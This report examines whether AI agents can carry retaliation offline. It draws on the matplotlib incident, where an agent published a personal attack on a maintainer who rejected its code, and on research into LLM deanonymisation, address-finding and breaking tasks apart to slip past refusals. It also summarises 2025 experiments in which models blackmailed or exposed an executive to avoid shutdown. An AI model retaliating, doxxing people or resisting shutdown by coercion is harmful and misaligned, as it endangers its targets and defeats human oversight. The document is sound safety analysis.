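# Whether AI agents can extend retaliation offline through emails, filings and hired humans

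## The claim that AI agents cannot reach people offline

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account, so it can act as well as answer. Its operator is the person or company that sets it up, gives it accounts and can shut it down. People see much of what agents produce, and some of these people are gatekeepers, such as software maintainers, editors, reviewers and officials, whose jobs include refusing things. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer refused an agent's code, and the agent published a long attack that identified him by his real name. This was retaliation, which means harming someone because of a decision they made. The term does not imply that an agent has feelings.

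People often respond to such incidents by saying that they stay on the internet. They argue that an agent can be rude about someone but cannot get that person fired, take them to court or send anyone to their door. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on the wider debate about whether AI could be dangerous at all, describes a cruder version of this argument, in which newcomers tend to focus on computers' lack of arms and legs and conclude that they cannot hurt anybody.

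The claim is that an AI agent can publish text that hurts someone but cannot cause consequences offline, in that person's job, legal position, home or safety. An agent has no job, so it cannot dismiss anyone or withhold a reference. It has no body, so it cannot turn up at a house, and no legal standing, so it cannot sue in its own name. It also lacks established relationships, such as a colleague who owes it a favour or an official who has learned over the years to trust its word. Any offline consequence therefore requires a person who holds some position and decides to use it, and that person can ask questions first or delete the message.

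Fear also strengthens the argument. A hostile message from a stranger frightens people partly because of what the stranger might do next. If the target knows that the sender is a program, most of that fear has no basis.

The usual reply is that software can affect the physical world in many ways. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes the belief that an AI would be confined to the digital world to a failure of imagination. Its examples are of a superintelligent system that takes over robots or recruits a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. These have little bearing on the agents that people run today, whose operators may have given them only a code-hosting account and a blog. Whether those agents can reach people offline is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by channel, meaning the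 route by which retaliation reaches a person, such as a letter to an employer or a lawsuit.

### The matplotlib case

The February incident is well documented and fits the claim. Matplotlib is the standard plotting library for the programming language Python, with roughly 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on his blog, Shambaugh (2026) described how volunteers like him were struggling with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. The project had responded by requiring that a human be involved in any new code and show an understanding of the changes. The pressure grew in early 2026 with the release of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and of Moltbook, a social network for those agents.

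An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep their code and discuss changes to it. The agent opened a pull request, or proposed code change, to matplotlib. It replaced one array operation with a faster equivalent in three files and reported that this cut the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or by 36%. Willison (2026) noted in his link blog that the task was labelled "Good first issue". The account's profile displayed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji of the kind OpenClaw users favour.

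Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was for human contributors. He had found the speed-up himself. In his second post, he explained that he had spent more time writing it up than the fix would have taken him, because the project uses such tasks to teach beginners. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

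*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log that the agent posted on its website, describes what the agent did over the next two hours or so. By its account, it looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his performance improvements, including one with a 25% speed-up. It used this record to accuse him of hypocrisy in a post on its public website. It then commented on the closed request with a link to the post and Shambaugh's username, so that he would see it. The log's list of lessons includes the line "Research is weaponizable".

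The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It attributed Shambaugh's decision to insecurity and prejudice and accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh reported that the post also presented invented details as fact, and that the agent had searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used some of it in its argument. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

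When Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, a reader showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. He found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that no person sat at the keyboard throughout, but weaker evidence about the attack itself, which took only an hour or two. In a March 2026 interview with Weiss for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a piece in a magazine for actuaries, Shambaugh acknowledged that somebody could have been steering for part of the time.

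#### The operator and the soul file

The operator came forward anonymously later in February. In an account that Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator said that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that it was switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator reported supervising it with replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and recalled responding only once to the agent's reports of negative feedback, with "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quoted an apology to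 Shambaugh in case the experiment had harmed him. Neither the operator nor anyone else has explained why the agent kept running for six more days.

The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a plain-text document that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session to define the agent's personality. OpenClaw supplies a default version, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included having strong opinions, not standing down when right, calling things out and championing free speech. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people usually use to get around a model's safety training.

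The limits in the file matter more to the question of reach than the bravado does. The agent was told not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private material, and everything else was "fair game". Read literally, these rules discourage doxxing (publishing or passing on someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent) but leave the agent free to write to an employer or a regulator. Such a prompt is a weak restraint anyway, since the first rule did not prevent the post.

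Shambaugh put odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run; research and writing too fast for a person; the agent's remark that guidance came only afterwards; no further attacks, which a troll would probably have made |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it and approved | 20% | An anonymous and unverifiable source; no activity logs beyond GitHub; the ability to message the agent throughout; six days of silence |
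| A human posed as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook |

The 75% covers two variants, and he thought the truth probably lay between them. In one, the operator wrote a combative soul file and neglected the consequences. In the other, the file drifted as the agent edited it.

These estimates come from one man, who was himself the target. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was warier, calling Rathbun an "alleged" agent and describing AI agents in general as overhyped, with Moltbook as the prime example. The apology supports two readings. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* took it as a sign that somebody was monitoring the agent, while Shambaugh thought an attentive operator would have taken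 down the original post as well. Shambaugh thinks it matters little to future targets whether a human directed the agent, because a tool that attacks on command is as troubling as one that attacks unprompted. He is probably right about targets, but the distinction matters for the claim that agents cannot reach people offline, because a human who directs an agent has the body, legal identity and motive that the agent is supposed to lack.

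#### What the post did, and what the agent left undone

The attack affected only people's opinions. Shambaugh told WTOP, a Washington radio station, that a day later the agent's post was on the first page of Google results for his name. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and readers had not seen the full exchange. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and retracted the article. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to vet his application and get the agent's version of events. That would fully count as reaching him offline, but it remained a worry. The project kept its rule on human contributors and did not accept the agent's code.

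Nobody has reported that the agent contacted an employer, an authority or a court, or that it hired anyone, and the available evidence suggests that it did not. Shambaugh counted the absence of further attacks as evidence against a malicious prankster. Rathbun's listed next steps were to watch for a response, keep contributing, document future incidents and consider an appeal to the other matplotlib maintainers. The appeal comes closest to an offline channel because it would have put a complaint before people who work with the target, but there is no sign that the agent made it. Offline contact still can't be ruled out, because the public logs cover only GitHub and would not include an email that its recipient ignored.

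Shambaugh was also hard to put pressure on through his work. He was a volunteer at matplotlib, so he had no salary there to threaten. *Revenge of the A.I. Bot* (2026), an episode of the podcast Hard Fork, mentions that he had founded a satellite-monitoring company, and a complaint to the head of that company might well have gone to Shambaugh himself. So although this agent stayed online, the case does not establish that it could not have acted offline.

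### What human retaliators do offline

Judging whether agents fall short of human retaliators requires knowing what human retaliators do, which depends heavily on their position. Some have insider power, which comes from holding a position over the target. A manager can dismiss, demote, reassign or suspend an employee, cut their hours, or refuse a reference. A professor can fail a student. These retaliators need no one's agreement, or only that of people who are used to giving it, and the harm is immediate.

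Everyone else is an outsider, who can turn up in person, write to the target's employer, complain to a licensing board or the police, file a lawsuit, circulate a home address, or pay somebody to do something unpleasant. Except for turning up in person, each of these is a message to an intermediary, meaning any person or institution that then acts on the target, whether or not it understands whose purpose it serves.

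| Form of retaliation | Position the retaliator needs | Who must act before the target feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion, suspension, bad reference | Authority over the target | Nobody else, or a compliant colleague |
| Letter or petition to an employer | None | The employer |
| Complaint to a regulator, professional body or police force | Usually none | An official who opens a file |
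| Lawsuit | A legal identity | A court that accepts the filing |
| Doxxing | None | Strangers who use the address |
| Visit, vandalism, assault | A body, or someone else's | Nobody else, or a hired person |

Agents lack insider power unless an operator who has it delegates some, but most people who resent a gatekeeper lack it too. An author whose paper a reviewer has rejected, or a contributor whose code a maintainer has refused, usually has no authority over the person responsible. An agent can do far less than a vengeful boss, but the claim is weaker when the comparison is with an aggrieved stranger, because much of what the stranger does offline begins with typing. The agent is then at a disadvantage only at the points in the table that require a legal identity or physical presence.

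*Online harms are hard meet a woman who is harder* (Burns, 2022) describes an outsider of this sort, a man who harassed a software developer named Mika for four years. He tried to bribe her and others through PayPal, and he started a petition on change.org to have her removed from a volunteer post. He had no authority over her, so he tried to use other people's. The companies whose services he used mostly acted quickly against him. Mika believed she got through it only because she could program her own blocklists and early-warning systems, and she still spent the four years on constant guard online and offline. An agent with a payment account and a browser could in principle copy his methods, and his persistence is easy to imitate because software does not get bored.

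Doxxing is the other standard way for outsiders to retaliate. *Outfoxing Doxing*, an article on the website of the Georgia State University Law Review, called it a frequent tactic of retaliation. The article's example was jurors, who are gatekeepers of a kind but do not volunteer for the role. It said that those in a politically charged trial might have no right to sue if angry citizens published their details.

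Figures on how often this happens are patchy, and better for insiders than for outsiders. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work, received 37,632 charges alleging retaliation in fiscal year 2020, or 55.8% of all charges. More people alleged retaliation than discrimination on any single ground. These are allegations rather than findings, and they cover only people who had complained of discrimination or helped someone else do so.

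For outsiders, the nearest equivalents are surveys of people in exposed roles. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Of these, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, 15% had received death threats, and six people reported a physical attack. In 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, found that 38% of the local election officials it surveyed had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. Much of the hostility was aimed at a role or an opinion rather than a particular refusal, so neither survey strictly measures retaliation. The percentages also can't be applied to everyone in these roles, because people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The surveys do indicate that hostility from strangers is an ordinary hazard of some public-facing work, and that people make many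 more threats than they carry out.

### When retaliation is serious enough to matter

US employment law has had to decide which unpleasant acts are serious enough to count as retaliation, and the Supreme Court did so in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). Sheila White operated a forklift at a railway yard in Memphis. After she complained that her supervisor had harassed her because she was a woman, the company moved her from the forklift to heavier and dirtier track work. It later suspended her for 37 days without pay, then reinstated her with back pay. The railway argued that none of this was serious enough to count, because her job description covered the track work and she eventually received her pay.

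The Court disagreed. It held that an employer's act is unlawful retaliation if it is "materially adverse", meaning that it might well dissuade a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination. The harm need not occur at work. As one example, the Court cited an employer who had filed false criminal charges against a former employee, which someone outside the workplace could also do. The standard is objective but sensitive to circumstances. Petty slights and minor annoyances do not meet it, but a schedule change that makes little difference to one worker may matter enormously to a parent of young children.

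The ruling binds employers, not agents, their operators or strangers in general, so this report only borrows its test. Adapted to agents, the test is whether an act might well dissuade a reasonable gatekeeper from refusing the next request. That is a way to measure a chilling effect, in which people refuse or speak less because they fear the consequences.

The matplotlib post did not deter Shambaugh. He told Weiss that he had never been fearful and was more excited about volunteering than before, and that he did not consider the post libellous, though his blog had repeatedly called it defamatory. But the test does not depend on one person's reaction, and Shambaugh was unusually well placed. He recalled that before the attack he had already removed his details from data brokers, frozen his credit reports and experimented with coding agents. Most importantly, he knew that the author was a program,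 so he did not read the rant as the work of an obsessive person who might come after him. A maintainer who did not know that could reasonably have been frightened. In a remark that Financial Express quoted, Shambaugh judged the attack ineffectual against him but thought that it would work today "against the right person".

On balance, the post seems to be a borderline case. A single tirade by a self-declared bot looks like a petty annoyance, but it is more serious when it appears near the top of the search results for a person's name. Unpaid gatekeepers have little reason to put up with that when they could make it stop by approving a small change. So an agent may be able to deter people without any offline reach. Offline reach would make the deterrence harder to dismiss, because a gatekeeper could no longer take comfort in knowing that the sender is a program.

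### Four questions for each channel

Public evidence is thin. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the matplotlib case, which includes one of Shambaugh's posts as *Report 6871* (2026). The entry's title still describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the attack. Other evidence is anecdotal. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post described having to delete a social media page after a stalker targeted it with 300 bots loaded with the commenter's personal information. Nobody has verified the story, and it concerns a human stalker with automated help. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the matplotlib incident, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and he asked whether anyone was collecting them. The only case he linked to was Shambaugh's.

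A short list of cases is poor evidence that agent retaliation is either rare or widespread. The target of an anonymous complaint has no obvious way to tell whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the attacker in the matplotlib case was easy to identify as a bot mainly because its own website labeled it as one. With so few complete cases, it makes sense to examine each channel separately and estimate how much of it an agent could manage. Four questions cover most of that assessment, and the matplotlib post provides a baseline for each.

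An agent delivers a message, filing or request alone if it gets it to the place where it could do harm without a human writing, approving or sending it. An agent can very probably do this with a blog post, and Shambaugh's 75% is a rough measure of the remaining doubt.

The claim is most plausible if it means that no one with power over the target will act on what an agent sends. An agent may send a thousand letters that the recipients all throw away. In February many strangers took the agent's side in comment threads, but none of them had authority over Shambaugh, and the people who ran the project with him did not give way.

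People have reason to hold back from retaliating because it takes up their time and can damage their reputation. The agent used about two hours of computing time and had no reputation to lose, while Shambaugh spent hours on the same day drafting a reply. Formal complaints and lawsuits can be an effective way to hurt someone even if they all fail, because they take up the target's time and money and cause worry.

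AI agents still depend on humans and credentials to reach people offline. Rathbun needed a GitHub account, access to commercial models and a virtual machine, all of which came from an operator who could have switched it off at any point in those six days. Other channels also require a verified email address, a signature under penalty of perjury, a bank card, or a person to carry out physical tasks, though agents can now hire people for errands on marketplaces such as RentAHuman. Each requirement gives somebody a chance to stop the agent and investigators a chance to trace its operator. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing the operator in his case would have meant a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google for the identity of whoever held it, and perhaps more after that.

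## Finding a target's identity, workplace and address

To go beyond posting online, an agent needs facts about its target. A letter to an employer requires the employer's name. A lawsuit requires the defendant's legal name and an address where somebody can serve the papers, and a visit requires knowing where the target lives or works. Shambaugh worked under his own name, so the matplotlib agent only had to search for it. Other gatekeepers are harder to identify, because forum moderators often use pseudonyms and many academic journals hide reviewers' names from authors.

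An agent may therefore have to link a pseudonym to a real person, build a profile of them that includes their workplace, and find their home address. Researchers have measured the first two tasks far more thoroughly than the third.

### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Deanonymisation, which means identifying the person behind a pseudonym or an anonymised text, predates language models. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public ratings on the film site IMDb. Their method needed structured data, such as ratings and dates, so ordinary forum posts were fairly safe unless a skilled investigator examined them. By 2024 Staab and colleagues had shown that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text, but those details alone are not enough to name the writer.

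Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

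Researchers describe such results using recall, the share of people whom the system names correctly, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are right. The same team's agent had more mixed results on three smaller groups.

| Group | People | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 25% | 90% |
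| Scientists in anonymised interviews | 33 | 27% | 82%, by the researchers' own judgement |

The team also built a pipeline that compares summaries of accounts, picks the most likely match and gives no answer when confidence is low. It worked in the opposite direction, from a named person to their pseudonymous account, which would suit a retaliator looking for embarrassing posts. The pipeline searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision it found 45% of them, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Recall fell gradually as the pool grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

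People are much easier to identify when they have written more. One test matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3% of users with one film in common between their two sets of posts and 48% of those with ten or more. A moderator with years of posts under one pseudonym is therefore much more exposed than a journal reviewer who has written only a two-page report. None of these experiments tried to identify an anonymous reviewer.

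All these recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, and people who do that tend to be less guarded in what they write. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar on the wider internet, since a well-calibrated system should not guess wrong more often about ordinary people. That is plausible, but their agent's precision fell to 72% on the academics, which is a reason for caution even though the sample was tiny.

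#### Later tests on interviews

The scientists in the table came from 1,250 interviews about AI at work that the AI company Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Earlier in 2026, Li recovered six identities from 24 of the scientists' interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then examined all 1,250 interviews, most of which were with people outside science. They repeated their searches and kept only names that came up consistently, which left 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody can confirm these matches because the true identities remain secret.

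Wen and Li needed answers they could check, so they generated 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five most accurate of the 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of cases and took from 41 seconds to over four minutes on average. With web access switched off, three models identified 15–28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. All three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

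The 48% rate comes from synthetic interviews about people with a public presence, written by a model that was told to include as many personal details as would sound natural. The search of real interviews, which produced the 3.4% rate, relied mainly on a small, cheap model and a strict check. The rate for an ordinary person who gives an ordinary interview is probably closer to 3.4%. Averaged across the set-ups, models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. Professors, who do much of the world's peer reviewing, leave a searchable trail of papers and affiliations.

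### Building a profile of a named person

An agent that already has its target's name has less to find. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a person's name and affiliation and collects facts from public pages, including text and landmarks in photographs. They tested it on 30 consenting first authors with papers at a computer science conference and compared it with human experts doing the same job.

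| Searcher | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini, the agent cost less than $3 per person and was slower than the humans, but it found six times as much. About seven of the 96 facts in each profile (7%) were false, while the humans made no mistakes. In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts, so the method is not limited to academics.

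Retaliation rarely requires 96 facts about the target, and an agent can write to an employer knowing only where the target works. Chen and colleagues did not really test whether an agent could find this for the academics, because they supplied the affiliation at the start, but for most professionals the workplace is the easiest fact to find. Longer profiles would matter more for putting pressure on people close to the target, because they included personal and professional relationships.

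### Obtaining a home address

Most people do not choose to publish their home address as they might their employer, but it gets out through property records, court filings and data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that brokers sell addresses for a few dollars or even cents and rarely make any serious check on the buyer. Sherman points out that keeping public records in filing cabinets protected people in practice, because a stranger had to know roughly where they lived and go to a government office in person. A broker's customer needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

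The most direct test of a chatbot took place in December 2025. For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré typed the names of 33 private individuals into the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, often adding only the word "address". Ten queries produced a correct current home address, seven an old home address, and four an accurate work address. Grok's answers also included phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses that Dupré had not requested. It refused outright only once. Grok was not a reliable way to find a current home address, but each search was free and took one line of typing.

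Earlier that week, Grok had given X users what appeared to be the home address of Dave Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports. Straight Arrow News' *Want to know where Barstool founder Dave Portnoy lives?* asked how X's rules against doxxing apply when an automated system breaks them. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed the disclosures as *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) and classed them as harm that had already happened. xAI did not respond to Dupré's request for comment. Its terms of service forbade users to violate anyone's privacy, but the list of harmful requests in Grok's published documentation did not specifically mention stalking or requests for personal information.

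An agent may be able to work out where someone lives without finding a written address. One volunteer in the study by Chen and colleagues had posted about cafés and restaurants with locations attached. The agent noticed a cluster of posts near the volunteer's workplace in one city and regular weekend posts from another, and inferred a weekly commute and the location of the family home. The volunteer confirmed both. This single case was chosen because it was striking, but it shows that removing an address from brokers' databases does not always hide it.

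### When the match is wrong

An agent that confidently names the wrong person directs its letters and complaints at a stranger, who does not know what the dispute is about and cannot end it by reversing a decision they never made. In about a dozen of Dupré's searches, Grok returned addresses for people other than the one she had asked about, often as lists of people with similar names. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes retrieved the right name but chose someone else, and 82% of those errors named a specific person.

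Even a small error rate produces many wrong matches in a large group. Suppose an agent compares one pseudonymous moderator with 100,000 named candidates, one of whom is the moderator, and its test wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000. The 99,999 strangers would produce about 100 wrong matches, against one right match at most. If the agent picked someone from that list at random, there would be roughly a 1% chance that it had the moderator. To expect fewer than one wrong match, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

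The pipeline that Lermen and colleagues built avoids this pile-up by returning only its best guess, or none. It can still go wrong when the account's owner is not among the candidates, because then every possible answer is false. They give a formula for the effect:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. TPR is the share of those accounts whose owner the system identifies correctly, and FMR is the share it attributes to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of all other accounts for which it names anybody. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 accounts through such a system and only 100 of their owners are among the candidates, so π is 0.01. The system identifies 50 of the 100 correctly and 5 wrongly. It also names somebody for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, which adds 99 wrong names. That makes 50 correct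 names and 104 wrong ones, a precision of about 32%.

A cautious system can reduce false matches by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of the people who could be found while keeping 90% precision. Filtering by the models' stated confidence also helps. For six set-ups in Wen and Li's tests, precision was 18% to 45% across all the names the models proposed, and 89% to 97% for those they marked as high-confidence.

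Confidence is a poor guide in other conditions, though. When Wen and Li searched the real interviews, they ran repeated checks on 72 transcripts that had produced a name, and the same person came up consistently for only 42. An agent that searches once and acts on the answer would skip those checks.

### What laws and refusals prevent

US law protects home addresses mainly for particular groups. In 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in New Jersey and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 bars data brokers from knowingly selling the home addresses of federal judges and their immediate families, and lets judges demand that others remove those addresses. Most states also run address confidentiality programmes, which give people a substitute address for public records. These programmes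 mainly serve survivors of domestic violence and stalking, though some states also admit election workers. Volunteer maintainers and journal reviewers don't qualify for these protections from their role alone.

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. But the law exempts lawfully public information, such as property records, which can include home addresses.

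Anti-doxxing laws apply once a person's details have been published. An Illinois law in force since 2024 lets victims sue a person who publishes their details with the intent that someone use them to harm or harass. Such laws are hard to apply to agents because the victim has to find the operator and prove what the operator intended, and an operator who never read the agent's output can deny intending anything. An agent may also put an address on an envelope or a court form without publishing it, in which case these laws may not apply.

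Developers' own rules are stricter than the law. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written standards, reproduces examples in which a model should decline to give out a mayor's personal mobile number or the home addresses of a company's staff. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all refused when Dupré asked them for addresses. In January 2026 Sherman asked those three and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anybody, and all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might look. Gemini listed people-search sites by name, and ChatGPT described the types of source, then named ten brokers after a follow-up question. The user still has to search those sites and buy the address. An agent with a browser and a payment account might be able to do both, although none of these tests had an agent buy an address.

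Models also refuse less often when someone splits the job into small tasks. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's own research mode refused every request for a profile, but the model refused only 3% of the time inside their agent, which asked it to do things like score a snippet or extract a fact. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks made almost no difference. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block such attacks, because people routinely ask models to summarise, search and rank.

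Wen and Li had more success with a privacy instruction, perhaps because their agents received the whole task at once. On a sample of 143 interviews, the instruction cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%, and two set-ups stopped identifying anyone correctly. However, in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its search had already retrieved it. Withholding the name is adequate for a chatbot whose user sees only the answer, but less reassuring for an agent that can act on what it has found without telling anyone. An operator who wants the name can also leave the instruction out.

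### Compared with a human searcher

Human doxxers use much the same material. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), based on the accounts of 18 doxxing victims in mainland China, traces most incidents to online arguments, including one about a basketball game. The victims believed their attackers had used searchable traces, institutional web pages, profiles matched across platforms and personal data bought from sellers. An agent could use most of these, but it would struggle to get the screenshots of private chats that some attackers obtained from the victims' acquaintances.

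An agent adds little to the search for a single target whose name is already known. A person with a search engine can usually find the target's employer in minutes, and data brokers sell addresses for a few dollars. A licensed private investigator can sometimes do better, because US law gives investigators access, for certain purposes, to driver records that are closed to the public. The human experts in the study by Chen and colleagues found fewer facts than the agent but got all of them right, which is more useful to someone who needs one correct address.

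The agent's advantage is greater when the target uses a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues say their agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours. Few people angry about a rejected contribution would spend those hours or pay someone else to, but with an agent that costs $1 to $4 an attempt, the effort is much less of a deterrent. An operator could also investigate every moderator on a forum for what it once cost to investigate one.

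That advantage may be smaller outside the settings researchers have tested. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for gathering public information, found that a group of studies on automated collection had tested only English-language sources on the open web, and none had included encrypted platforms or material altered to mislead searchers. A gatekeeper who writes in another language or has planted false details may be harder for an agent to find than these results suggest.

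## Messages to employers, colleagues and family

An agent that knows where its target works can write to the people there. It needs an account to send from, recipients who matter to the target or have power over them, and an accusation those recipients might take seriously. Preparing and sending the message is mostly research and writing, which language models do well. The recipient can then ignore it, ask about it or act on it. The best-documented cases each cover part of this sequence, and in none of them does an accusation reach a real target's employer.

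### The 2025 blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which an agent chooses to do something harmful and against its company's interests to protect itself or reach a goal. VentureBeat reported that the researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where the models could read company email and act on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that a fictional executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair.

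Most of the time, the models for which the press gave figures threatened him. In one message, Claude told Johnson that his wife, another named person and the board would all receive "detailed documentation" of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat and PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reported these rates:

| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
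|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In some runs, models disclosed the damaging information instead of threatening to. Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated company system, emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, and falsely claimed that company policy required it to notify her. According to the plan that PYMNTS reproduced, the aim was to create a personal crisis that would keep Johnson too busy to carry out the shutdown. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote that Gemini had forwarded the incriminating emails to an address that reached every employee. These are single examples and do not show how often models disclosed information without first making a threat.

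These messages were dangerous because the agent knew a true secret, had the emails to prove it and had an account inside the company. An agent retaliating against a volunteer maintainer who rejected its code would normally have none of these. The simulated company had in effect given the model a trusted employee's access, so the experiments are better evidence about agents that turn on their own organisations than about agents that attack strangers.

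#### Was the scenario contrived?

Critics objected that the researchers had built a situation that left the model almost no option but blackmail. Lynch largely conceded that the scenario had taken effort to build. He said, in a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, that the team had gone through hundreds of prompts and kept adding details, such as an unreachable chief executive, employees who had already failed to change the decision, and a close deadline. One critic, Wyatt Walls, attributed the behaviour to a single line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without that line, and that prompts tuned on one Claude model had worked unchanged on models from other companies.

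Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had dismissed the research as unserious, but then rewrote the scenario to resemble ordinary use and removed features that might have justified alarm. Claude Opus 4 still very often acted strategically to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original results.

Zvi added that a model that can tell a test is artificial should, if anything, behave better in it. Consistent with this, when the researchers had Claude judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. But the comparison relies on Claude's stated judgement, and the runs it judged real may have differed in other ways.

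Even a contrived scenario can establish an ability, and these models could work out whose knowledge of the affair would hurt Johnson most and write to that person convincingly. The objection is right that the blackmail rates are poor forecasts of what agents do in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' caution that real deployments usually offer subtler alternatives. The rate also fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage.

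Lynch said one reason nobody had seen this outside the laboratory was that agents at the time could often read email but not send it, or needed a person's approval to act. Operators have since given many agents more freedom.

### Newer models in simulation

The 2025 rates are also weak evidence about current models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, including in the system cards (safety reports) for later Claude models. In their own study, they looked for other failures by testing 14 models from six developers in simulated workplaces.

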